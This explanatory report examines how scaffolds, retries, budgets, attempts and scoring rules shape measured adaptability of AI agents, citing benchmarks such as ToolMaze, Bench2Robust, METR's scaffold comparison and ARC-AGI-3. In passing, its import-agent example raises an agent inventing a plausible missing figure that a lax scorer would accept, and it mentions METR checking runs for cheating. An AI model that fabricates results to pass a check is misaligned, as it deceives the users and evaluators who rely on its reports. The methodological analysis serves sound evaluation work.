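# How scaffolding, retries and budgets change measured AI agent adaptability

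## What an adaptability score is and which settings it depends on

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, such as by querying a database, editing a file, sending a message or running code. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. Most of these tests are designed as if every tool will work. In real use, services go down, interfaces change and permissions lapse, so in newer tests, many of them from 2026, evaluators break something on purpose and record what the agent does next.

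In this field, an obstacle is anything that blocks the agent's expected route to its goal. Adaptability is the ability to reach the goal, or to recognise that it is out of reach, after meeting an obstacle the agent had no warning of. An adaptability score measures that ability. The score depends on the model and on many choices the evaluator makes, though readers tend to attribute it to the model alone. Some of those choices change the score as much as switching models would.

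### The agent loop

Wolfe, in *Agent Evaluation*, defines an agent simply as a language model that uses tools in a loop without supervision. On each turn, the software sends the model a text containing the task, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model may reply with a request for an action, such as fetching a page of data. The software then carries out the action, adds the result, which engineers call the observation, to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the software stops the loop.

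This software is usually called the scaffold, though many sources call it a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) identifies scaffold decisions at every step of the loop: what goes into the prompt, how to read the model's output, what to do with an error, whether to repeat a failed call, how to shorten the record when it grows too long, and when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

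A hypothetical agent must compile a year of import figures from a data service that supplies them one month at a time. It receives the figures for January to April, but the service rejects its request for May.

The right response depends on why the service refused. If the service is briefly overloaded, the agent should wait and ask again. If it has closed for good but a second service carries the same figures, asking again wastes time, and the agent should switch. If nobody supplies the May figures any longer, the agent should stop and report that the table is incomplete and why. Inventing a plausible number for May is worse than any of these, though a careless scoring rule would accept it.

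### Obstacles and the responses they call for

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tests these three cases by adding a layer between the agent and its tools in existing benchmarks for customer-service and function-calling agents. The layer assigns each episode to a scenario. In S1, the original route stays open and a retry can succeed. In S2, the layer blocks one route for the whole episode, and the agent can reach the goal only through an equivalent tool. In S3, it blocks every route, and the right response is to escalate to a human.

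Fixing the scenario in advance keeps random failures from distorting the measurement. Otherwise, an agent that blindly repeats everything can look robust because a fault happened to vanish on the next call, and a sensible retry can look like a mistake because the fault happened to persist.

Each call to an open tool runs without a fault with probability 0.60 and otherwise gets one of nine random faults. Six produce a visible error, such as a timeout, a rate limit or rejected credentials. The other three are silent, and the tool returns a normal-looking answer with missing fields, outdated values or numbers off by 10 to 25 percent. The layer never injects more than two random faults in a row on the same tool, so a fixed rule of "try three times" gets past every visible random fault in S1 without any judgement, but such a rule fails in S2.

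An agent can also fail by giving up too early. Chen and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent had finished two of a customer's three requests when a lookup for the third returned an error about a missing field. The agent immediately handed the customer to a human and left the last order uncancelled.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults differently. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, classifies each fault as explicit or implicit, and as transient or permanent. An explicit transient fault comes with a web status code such as 429 (too many requests) or 503 (temporarily unavailable). An explicit permanent one comes with 403 (forbidden) or 410 (gone). An implicit fault looks like a normal answer but has the wrong content, such as a negative price, or the weather in Tokyo for a question about Beijing. The import agent should wait after a 503 and look elsewhere after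 a 410. If the message were only "request failed", it would have to guess which to do, so the wording of errors is a setting too.

The two benchmarks score stopping differently. ToolMaze counts a clean halt as success when a permanent fault hits a task with only one route. Bench2Robust uses S3, the stopping case, only for training, because the scorers of the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for correct stopping. Its published scores therefore cover only retrying and switching, and don't penalize an agent for failing to stop when it should.

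### Four measures

**Task success** is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task, or halts correctly where the scoring rule allows for that.

**Degradation** is the success rate with every tool working minus the success rate under disturbance. Chen and colleagues measured it for seven models on ten sets of tasks and found a drop in 69 of the 70 model and task-set pairs, the largest being 46.7 percentage points. On the smallest sets, differences of about 5 to 7 points are within noise. Measuring degradation reveals differences between models that ordinary testing misses. On one set of retail tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B and the far larger Qwen3-235B scored 56.1 and 57.9 percent with working tools, then 15.8 and 42.1 percent with faulty ones. A small drop can simply reflect a low starting score. On telecom tasks, Qwen3-4B lost only 1.8 points, but it had scored just 21.1 percent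 with working tools.

**Recovery rate** leaves out the runs in which the agent never met the fault. Zhu and colleagues define it as

recovery rate = (runs that met the fault and responded validly) ÷ (runs that met the fault)

where a valid response is a retry for a transient fault, a switch to another path, or a halt when the task is unsolvable. The agent can recover and still fail the task later for some unrelated reason. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 90.6 percent of the explicit transient faults it met and completed 75.5 percent of the tasks. Its success with no faults at all was about the same, at 77.0 percent under the standard prompt, so most of what it failed it would probably have failed anyway.

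**Recovery cost** measures wasted effort. Let *c* be the number of tool calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, and *c*\* the smallest number that would have sufficed. Then

cost of a run = 1 − *c*\* ÷ max(*c*, *c*\*) if the task succeeded, and 1 if it failed.

An agent that needed four calls and used six has a recovery cost of one third. Zhu and colleagues average this over all runs and count a run that never reached the fault as zero, which lowers the average. On single-route tasks with an explicit permanent fault, under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on task success (6 against 1 percent) and recovery rate (13.8 against 7.6 percent), but its recovery cost was higher (88.5 against 78.8 percent), probably because the Qwen model more often failed before reaching the fault. Recovery cost is safe to compare only between agents that reached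 the fault about equally often.

### The score as a function of its settings

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a benchmark score as S(*m*, *c*, *j*), the result of model *m* under scaffold *c* as graded by scorer *j*. They had a strong reason to separate the three because of what happened with their own benchmark. As in the import agent's case, it involves a trade-data service that produces faults, and its original scaffold did the retrying itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5 on it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

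For adaptability the list needs to be longer. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, counts permissions, retry limits, step limits and timeouts as parts of what an evaluator is evaluating. Written out in full:

score = S(model, scaffold, tools, retries, budget, attempts, scoring rule)

"Tools" here includes the feedback they return. A retry repeats a failed action within one run. The budget limits the steps, time or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) that a run may use. An attempt is a fresh run with no memory of earlier ones. The protocol is everything in the brackets except the model.

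Suppose the import agent faces 100 tasks. In 40, the first service recovers if the agent retries. In another 40, only a second service has the data, and in the remaining 20, the data isn't available anywhere. The evaluator starts with a strict protocol and relaxes the settings one at a time, keeping each change. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting relaxed | Change to the protocol | Tasks passed (invented) |
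|---|---|---|
| None | Plain prompt, one service, no automatic retries, small budget, one attempt, credit only for a full table | 22 |
| Scaffold | Prompt warns that tools may fail | 28 |
| Tools | Agent gets access to the second service | 43 |
| Retries | Scaffold waits and repeats failed calls | 51 |
| Budget | Ten times as many tokens | 58 |
| Attempts | Five attempts, a pass if any one succeeds | 69 |
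| Scoring rule | Credit for correctly reporting that the data do not exist | 83 |

The model is the same in every row. The size of each step depends on the order in which the settings are changed, since a larger budget helps little if the agent's only service has shut. The third row also involves a less visible change in the obstacles. Without access to the second service, the 40 tasks that call for a switch can't be completed, and an agent that stops and says so has behaved correctly. The evaluator's setup therefore partly determines whether an obstacle belongs to S2 or S3.

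Real settings can have effects this large. Zhu and colleagues ran every model with both a standard prompt and the warning prompt. On explicit transient faults, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49.0 to 75.5 percent. On single-route tasks where the correct response was to halt, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 5 to 39 percent. The standard prompt requires the agent to complete every sub-task and never mentions halting, so part of DeepSeek's gain may come from telling the model that stopping is allowed.

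A change meant to help an agent can lower its score on some kinds of failure. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a block of recovery advice, its score rose by 18 to 25 points on timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses, but fell by 4.6 points on silently falsified numbers.

The scoring rule can also count a successful adaptation as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports eight solutions on OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, that reached the goal by a valid alternative path but were missed by the automatic checkers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure. Agents that are good at finding alternative paths will be mis-scored in this way more often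 than agents that stick to the expected one.

### Three questions that need three protocols

The right row of the table to publish depends on what the reader wants to know. Accordingly, the draft guidance that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* starts with practices for defining the objective and choosing benchmarks to suit it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* objects that people read a single score in incompatible ways, sometimes as a property of the model and sometimes as a property of a deployed agent. For adaptability, it helps to separate three questions.

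To find out which model is better under equal conditions, an evaluator should freeze every setting except the model. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in enterprise software, does this in its main leaderboard by giving each model one attempt per task, low reasoning effort, 16,384 tokens, 30 turns and 20 minutes. It excludes infrastructure failures but counts a model's own failure to finish in time. This is fair to the models, but the choice of settings can still change the ranking. On ToolMaze's explicit transient faults, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 68.0 to 49.0 percent when both got the standard prompt, but lost by 71.3 to 75.5 percent when both got the warning prompt. A ranking must therefore hold under several frozen protocols to count as a fact about the models.

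To measure what an ordinary user will get, the evaluator should test the product as it ships, with default settings and one attempt, and count failures caused by outages. Obstacles need to occur about as often as they do in real use. Bench2Robust's clean-call rate of 60 percent is a deliberate stress test. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 95 percent without changing the agent, Qwen3-4B's success on the same retail tasks rose from 21.6 to 53.2 percent. Users also care about consistency, which an average can hide. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time.

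*What could a determined deployer reach?* A determined deployer is a person or organisation willing to spend money, time and skill on getting the most out of a model. They will not keep to the evaluator's token limit or settle for a plain prompt. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, adding a list of alternative tools and some recovery rules to the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score from 23.2 to 33.7 percent without retraining. Anyone who knows their own tools could write such a list. The protocol for this question must therefore let the evaluator improve the scaffold on practice tasks and must supply the tools a deployer would have. It must also allow repeated attempts where a deployer could pick out the good one, usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The evaluator must then plot the score against spending as a capability curve. The result is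 still a lower bound, because a deployer may find settings that the evaluator did not try.

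## How much the scaffold changes the score

Evaluators comparing models usually put them all in the same plain scaffold, while companies that rely on an agent often buy or build a more elaborate one. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. In some experiments, changing the scaffold moved the score by no more than chance could explain, and in others by 28 or 39 points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general agent benchmarks rather than tests of obstacle recovery, but several of the researchers also recorded what agents did after an error.

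### What each part does after an obstacle

ReAct, the simplest control loop, adds nothing to the basic agent loop, so after a tool fails, what happens next depends entirely on the model's next reply. Triframe, a scaffold from the evaluation organisation METR, adds a check before each action. One subagent gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the top-rated one. A proposal to repeat a hopeless request can therefore be rejected in favour of a better one, but each step requires many more model calls.

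A written plan can help because the agent can still use it after a step fails. If the import agent's plan lists twelve months of data to find without specifying a source, the rest of the plan still holds when a request for May is refused. But a plan that also specifies the method can keep the agent trying one that no longer works. The effect of planning also varies by model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), planning made the weakest model's runs longer and the strongest models' runs shorter.

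Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once (its context window), so the scaffold has to drop or shorten some of it. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when this does harm. The agent learned a fact early in an episode and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, GPT-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens but the agent could look the fact up again, it did so and still scored 200 out of 200. When it couldn't look the fact up, it scored 15 out of 200, about what guessing would give. Trimming therefore lowered the score by 92.5 percentage points more when the agent couldn't look the fact up than when it could (90 percent interval 89.5 to 95.5). Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it declined to choose where GPT-6-luna guessed.

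An import agent that forgets a refusal can ask again and lose only one call, but if it forgets a notice that appeared once and named the replacement service, it may have lost its only workaround. Adding a single sentence that invited GPT-6-luna to restate whatever it wanted to carry forward raised its score on facts it could not retrieve again from 7.5 to 28.5 percent.

Agents do extra work even when they can recover the information a scaffold removes. When *Context Has a Price* (2026) cut every long command output to its beginning and end, runs grew by about eight commands. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, agents under aggressive compression listed files more than four times as often as agents with long retention, because they were rebuilding the lost information. An observer who counted actions could mistake this for a resourceful search for alternatives.

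A main agent can start subagents for side tasks such as searching a codebase, which keeps long searches out of the main record. But the main agent receives only the subagent's report, so if the report omits that a source refused access, the main agent has no cue to look for another. The size of each effect is unclear because researchers have mostly compared whole scaffolds that also differ in other ways.

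A stopping rule that ends runs too readily keeps the agent from trying the second service, while one that is too lax lets it repeat a refused request until the budget runs out. *SHarP* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose scaffold included an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. After filling the cart correctly, the agent made 26 more searches and 26 product queries, changed nothing, and hit the execution limit. Without that instruction, it chose the same five products at the same price and stopped by itself.

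### METR's comparison of plain and specialised scaffolds

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sceptics had suggested that METR's plain scaffolds understate what models can do, given how much work AI companies put into their own coding agents. METR had already measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the plain scaffold ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in another, Triframe. In February 2026, it compared those results with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned these agents for their own models, and both agents give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep to-do lists.

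METR modified the products slightly, adding messages about the remaining token budget and automatic retries for model requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which the products did far worse than its own scaffolds and read the transcripts. Some of these failures came from scoring code that rejected correct answers containing spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also checked the runs for cheating.

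METR used the bootstrap to judge whether the remaining difference was real. This method redraws the results at random many times and recomputes the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples, which is close to even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

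The transcripts are more direct evidence about adaptability. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code drew up a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step. It submitted that solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may be biased against unticking items on a list. Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that never printed the results, so it got no information from them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

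METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and can step in when the agent goes wrong, whereas in its tests the agent works alone. METR also concedes that its versions of the products were rough, that prompts against giving up early might have helped moderately, and that a GPT-5 variant trained for Codex might have done better there. A token shortage is a less likely explanation, since quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result.

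The bootstrap shares show how often one scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Each product was therefore compared with whichever of METR's scaffolds seemed to suit its model better. The result shows that a good plain scaffold can match a specialised one, but not that every plain scaffold can.

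### Studies that found larger effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a gap of 28 points between scaffolds running the same model. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. The study compared three scaffolds: ReAct, one with a planner, an actor and a rater that could send the work back, and one in which the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent in ReAct and 84 percent in the scaffold with the rater.

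A software defect broke 43 of the 258 attempts that Opus made with the rater, and the 28-point gap excludes broken attempts. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points (95 percent interval 6 to 22). The defect occurred when a request for a web page returned an error that the software couldn't read. Excluding the broken attempts therefore removes cases in which the agent had just met an obstacle, which probably makes the scaffold look more helpful than it is.

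The ReAct agents also had different tools. They had a web browser instead of a search tool, and they had no text editor. Only the two planning scaffolds shared a toolset, so the comparison between them is cleaner. The scores on the harder questions, with broken attempts counted as failures, were as follows.

| Model | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then carry out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
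| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6 | 22.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0 | 59.7 | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8 | 65.5 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.2 | 86.0 | +10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | 82.2 | +4.3 |

With equal tools, the structure of the loop had little effect on Opus's score but a large effect on Haiku's and Gemini's, in opposite directions.

In Starace's tests on the harder questions, 38 percent of attempts that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer with ReAct, compared with 57 percent with the rater and 51 percent with the plan written in advance. This measure is stricter than the recovery rate Zhu and colleagues use for ToolMaze, which requires only a valid response to the fault. The results fit the idea that a rater, or a plan that stays in place, helps after a failure, but the toolsets differed here too. ReAct agents also made 22 tool calls per attempt, against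 9 and 6 for the others, so they had more chances to hit errors. Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, and an explicit planning step may add less for a model that already reasons at length before it acts.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly, with seven scaffolds, ten models and 274 general office and software tasks. It gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

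Part of the Qwen result is a failure to adapt. In the 261 Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called tools that did not exist 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Qwen could have read text files through Goose's command line, as other models did. OpenCode has a file-reading tool of the kind Qwen tried to call, so its runs didn't include this unintended obstacle.

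Getting past such an error doesn't guarantee success. In a task about restoring certificates, Qwen in Goose eventually gained access to the files and database it needed, but it never wrote down a plan and left out six required outputs. In OpenCode, Qwen had written a plan by the eighth model request and carried it out. Yao and colleagues found that agents recovered in some way from 89.8 percent of the tool errors in their sample of general tasks, so most of the difference between the scaffolds must have come from other kinds of mistakes or from what agents did after recovering.

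On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch doesn't report uncertainty intervals or the number of runs, and each figure compares the two scaffolds with the largest gap. The figures are therefore better evidence that large gaps occur than of how large the gap usually is.

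*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest data, covering 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and recording the cost of each run. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data after it had grown to 18 models. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in scores. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. On GAIA, switching from the leaderboard's general scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and hurt others. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate.

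This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good scaffold or an easy benchmark. Nearly every comparison is also with the same general scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues call the analysis a first pass and warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

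### Similar scores at very different prices

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, presented at ICML 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and the 95 percent intervals included zero for all but the largest gap. Tokens per solved task, however, differed by up to 40-fold. Each scaffold also had its own pattern of failure, regardless of the model. OpenCode agents idled until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK agents tended to make mistakes when checking their work or run out of turns.

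*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger test of coding agents, found similar results when it ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32 percent of the variation in success, the model for 2.7 percent and the scaffold for 0.3 percent. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three, so the scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model.

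At the extreme, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialist scaffold could match the general one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in AI makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so switching scaffolds in this case would be worth about two years of progress. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in the scaffold Nanobot as in OpenClaw but earned full marks on fewer tasks, 24.8 percent against 31.0 percent.

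When a run has a token limit, differences in token use can affect the score. An agent that needs twice as many tokens as another to solve a task will look just as capable if the budget is large, and much less capable if it is tight.

### Why the findings diverge

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how a limit can create a scaffold effect. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two configurations of one coding scaffold. In the first, the model saw the whole conversation, and the run ended when the conversation filled the context window, even if the task was unfinished. In the second, the scaffold shortened older tool results once the window was half full. It left the newest four intact and kept only the beginning and end of the others, with tighter length limits for older results.

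On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. On 316 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, with a window of 49,152 tokens, it raised the number from 31 to 72. Both gains were highly significant in paired tests, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified was no longer significant when Lewis treated each code repository as one observation and corrected for multiple tests. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations scored about the same on both sets.

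Trimming may not account for all of the gain, because the second configuration also did two other things. It detected stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way, and prompted the model to try something different. It also prevented a few predictable command errors. Lewis did not test these parts separately. The stall detector helps the model recover from obstacles, so some of the gain may be the kind that an adaptability test would record. The first configuration was also a weak baseline, since few deployers would use a scaffold that stops when the context window is full.

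METR's agents, by contrast, had millions of tokens each, so a better scaffold had little token shortage to relieve. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a test of a tighter cap on tool output and calls it inconclusive, because the logs didn't show whether any output had reached the cap. If none had, the cap couldn't have changed the score.

The fit between model and scaffold is another source of disagreement. Yao and colleagues measure it as

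interaction = score of the pair − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

If models and scaffolds contributed independently, each pair's score would equal the model's average plus the scaffold's average, minus the overall average. In the reported results, Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8 across scaffolds, Goose averages 62.5 across models, and the overall average is 65.0. Qwen in Goose should therefore score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3, but it scored 25.9, which is 24.4 points lower. A study that tested Goose with Qwen would report a large scaffold effect, while one that tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 71.5, would report almost none.

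Some of this fit comes from training. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers further trained the same model in different scaffolds. The model improved by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex. Presumably it had already learned to work in Qwen Code but not in Codex. A deployer who can retrain a model can therefore close gaps that look like fixed properties of a model and scaffold pairing.

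The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. Coding tasks often need little more than a command line, which almost any scaffold provides, while web research and office work depend more on which tools the scaffold offers and what it keeps in the record. But the type of task can't be the whole explanation, because results vary widely even within coding. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. The contrast with the 0.3 percent in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is probably due in large part to which scaffolds and models each team picked. Three competent scaffolds will differ little, and adding a bad one makes the measured scaffold effect large. The selection of scaffolds and models probably also strongly affects the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that scaffolds explain more variation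 than models.

Finally, some of the differences are noise. In a 50-task comparison, an 8-point difference is four tasks. Even if several scaffolds are equally good, luck will produce a gap between the best and worst scores. With seven scaffolds and one run each, chance may account for a fair part of the 5.0 to 9.5 points that Yao and colleagues found for most models.

They also ran a check closer to a deployer's situation, choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and testing that choice on others. Compared with using a single good scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction and raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. So the gap between the worst and best scaffolds is a poor guide to how much a deployer gains by switching from a decent scaffold to the best one available. The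 larger risk for an evaluator is unknowingly using a scaffold that fits the model badly.

But all of these deployers choose among existing scaffolds. A determined deployer could build a new one for a particular job, and the comparisons don't measure how much that would add to the score.

### Do stronger models depend less on scaffolds?

Many researchers expect stronger models to need less help from the software around them. Epoch AI says that scaffolds affect weaker models more, and its two figures, 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, are consistent with this. In Yao and colleagues' data on ten models, those with higher average scores also varied less from scaffold to scaffold, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. But part of this correlation comes from how it is calculated. A very low score on one scaffold both lowers a model's average and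 increases its spread, so the two would be correlated even if stronger models were just as sensitive to scaffolds.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but concluded that the data contradicted this. The prediction did hold for Anthropic's models on the easier GAIA questions. With the broken attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest.

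That reversal depends on the ReAct runs, which had different tools. Between the two scaffolds that shared a toolset, the gap on the harder questions was about 20 points for Haiku and less than 5 for Sonnet and Opus, much closer to what Starace had predicted. Gemini is again an exception, since it was among the strongest models in the study and still gained almost 11 points from the right scaffold. The evidence against the claim is therefore weaker than Starace's headline result suggests, but some remains.

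Scores may seem independent of the scaffold partly because some tasks are easy. Opus solved 83 percent of the easier questions in a plain scaffold, which left little room for a better one to improve its score. A stricter measure of success can also show larger differences between scaffolds. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks on which it earned full marks ranged from 23.0 to 32.1 percent.

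Yao and colleagues provide one small piece of evidence on obstacle recovery itself. They marked 71 of their tasks as requiring recovery. On these, Gemma-4-31B, one of the two weakest models, scored 16.0 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose, compared with 3.3 points higher on the other tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a stronger model, scored 3.8 points lower in OpenCode than in Goose on the recovery tasks. For Gemma, at least, the scaffold mattered about five times as much on recovery tasks as on the others, so a comparison that left out recovery tasks would have missed most of the difference.

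## Scaffolds that supply part of the solution

Suppose the import agent's developer knows that the first data service sometimes refuses requests, and writes a rule into the scaffold to fetch any missing month from the second service. The agent now gets past the refusal for May every time. The developer worked out the answer before the run began and the model only followed it, but an evaluator would count this as successful adaptation. If both services closed and a third opened, the rule would not help, and the score would not show how the model would handle the change.

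Scaffolds differ in how specific this help is. A general scaffold, such as ReAct or Codex, contains no knowledge of the tasks in the test. A scaffold tuned to a benchmark contains methods that suit that benchmark's tasks in general, such as an instruction to map every maze before heading for the exit. A scaffold written for one environment contains facts about that environment and, in the extreme case, the exact moves that solve it.

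### A ladder of guidance

Guidance can also be optional or compulsory. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of guidance on one task. Claude Code had to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. Fixed software then trained a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) on them and returned the model's average score on eight benchmarks. The agent had ten rounds to improve its selection. It had to notice when an approach had stopped helping and try another, but nothing breaks in this task, so it doesn't directly test recovery from obstacles.

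| Guidance | What the agent has to do | Mean score | Best score | Rounds that tried a new kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | Run the loop, with no advice on method | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| List of strategies | Nothing more; the list is optional | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Summaries of research papers | Nothing more; the summaries are optional | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Self-research | Justify every change with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
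| Adapt papers | Choose a published method each round and turn it into working code | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

With the open prompt, the agent found a workable selection early and then mostly adjusted the proportions of the data sources. When given optional advice, it named more ambitious methods in its plans but still implemented low-effort variants of what it already had. It changed direction in most rounds only when it was required to adapt a published method. One of those sessions produced the best selection of all, after several failed attempts with other methods.

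The average scores are weaker evidence because the top rung beat the open prompt by 0.3 points, while scores across its own sessions had a standard deviation of 0.8. The self-research rule lowered the average, so stricter guidance isn't always better. The last column relies on labels from Claude Opus 4.7, which also did the work.

Even on the top rung, the agent chose which method to use and how to adapt it. A scripted pipeline would go one step further and fix the method too, leaving the model only to carry it out. An open-prompt score indicates whether an agent abandons a stale approach by itself, whereas a top-rung score indicates whether it can when forced. Kang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the scaffold's strength along with the score.

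### Games without instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark to keep human preparation out of the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by playing. The games measure how an agent copes with a situation that nobody prepared it for. They too don't test obstacle recovery, because they don't break an expected route partway through.

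The score rewards learning with few moves. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the number taken by roughly the middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Beating the human earns a small capped bonus. An unfinished level scores zero.

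Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. An agent that matches the human on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or calculation, so a scaffold that helps the model think longer or remember more before each move can raise the score without penalty. To limit its costs, ARC Prize stops a run when the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4 percent. But a stopped agent also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight.

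### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra received two headline scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent in its Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but there is a gap between the harnesses at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
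|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

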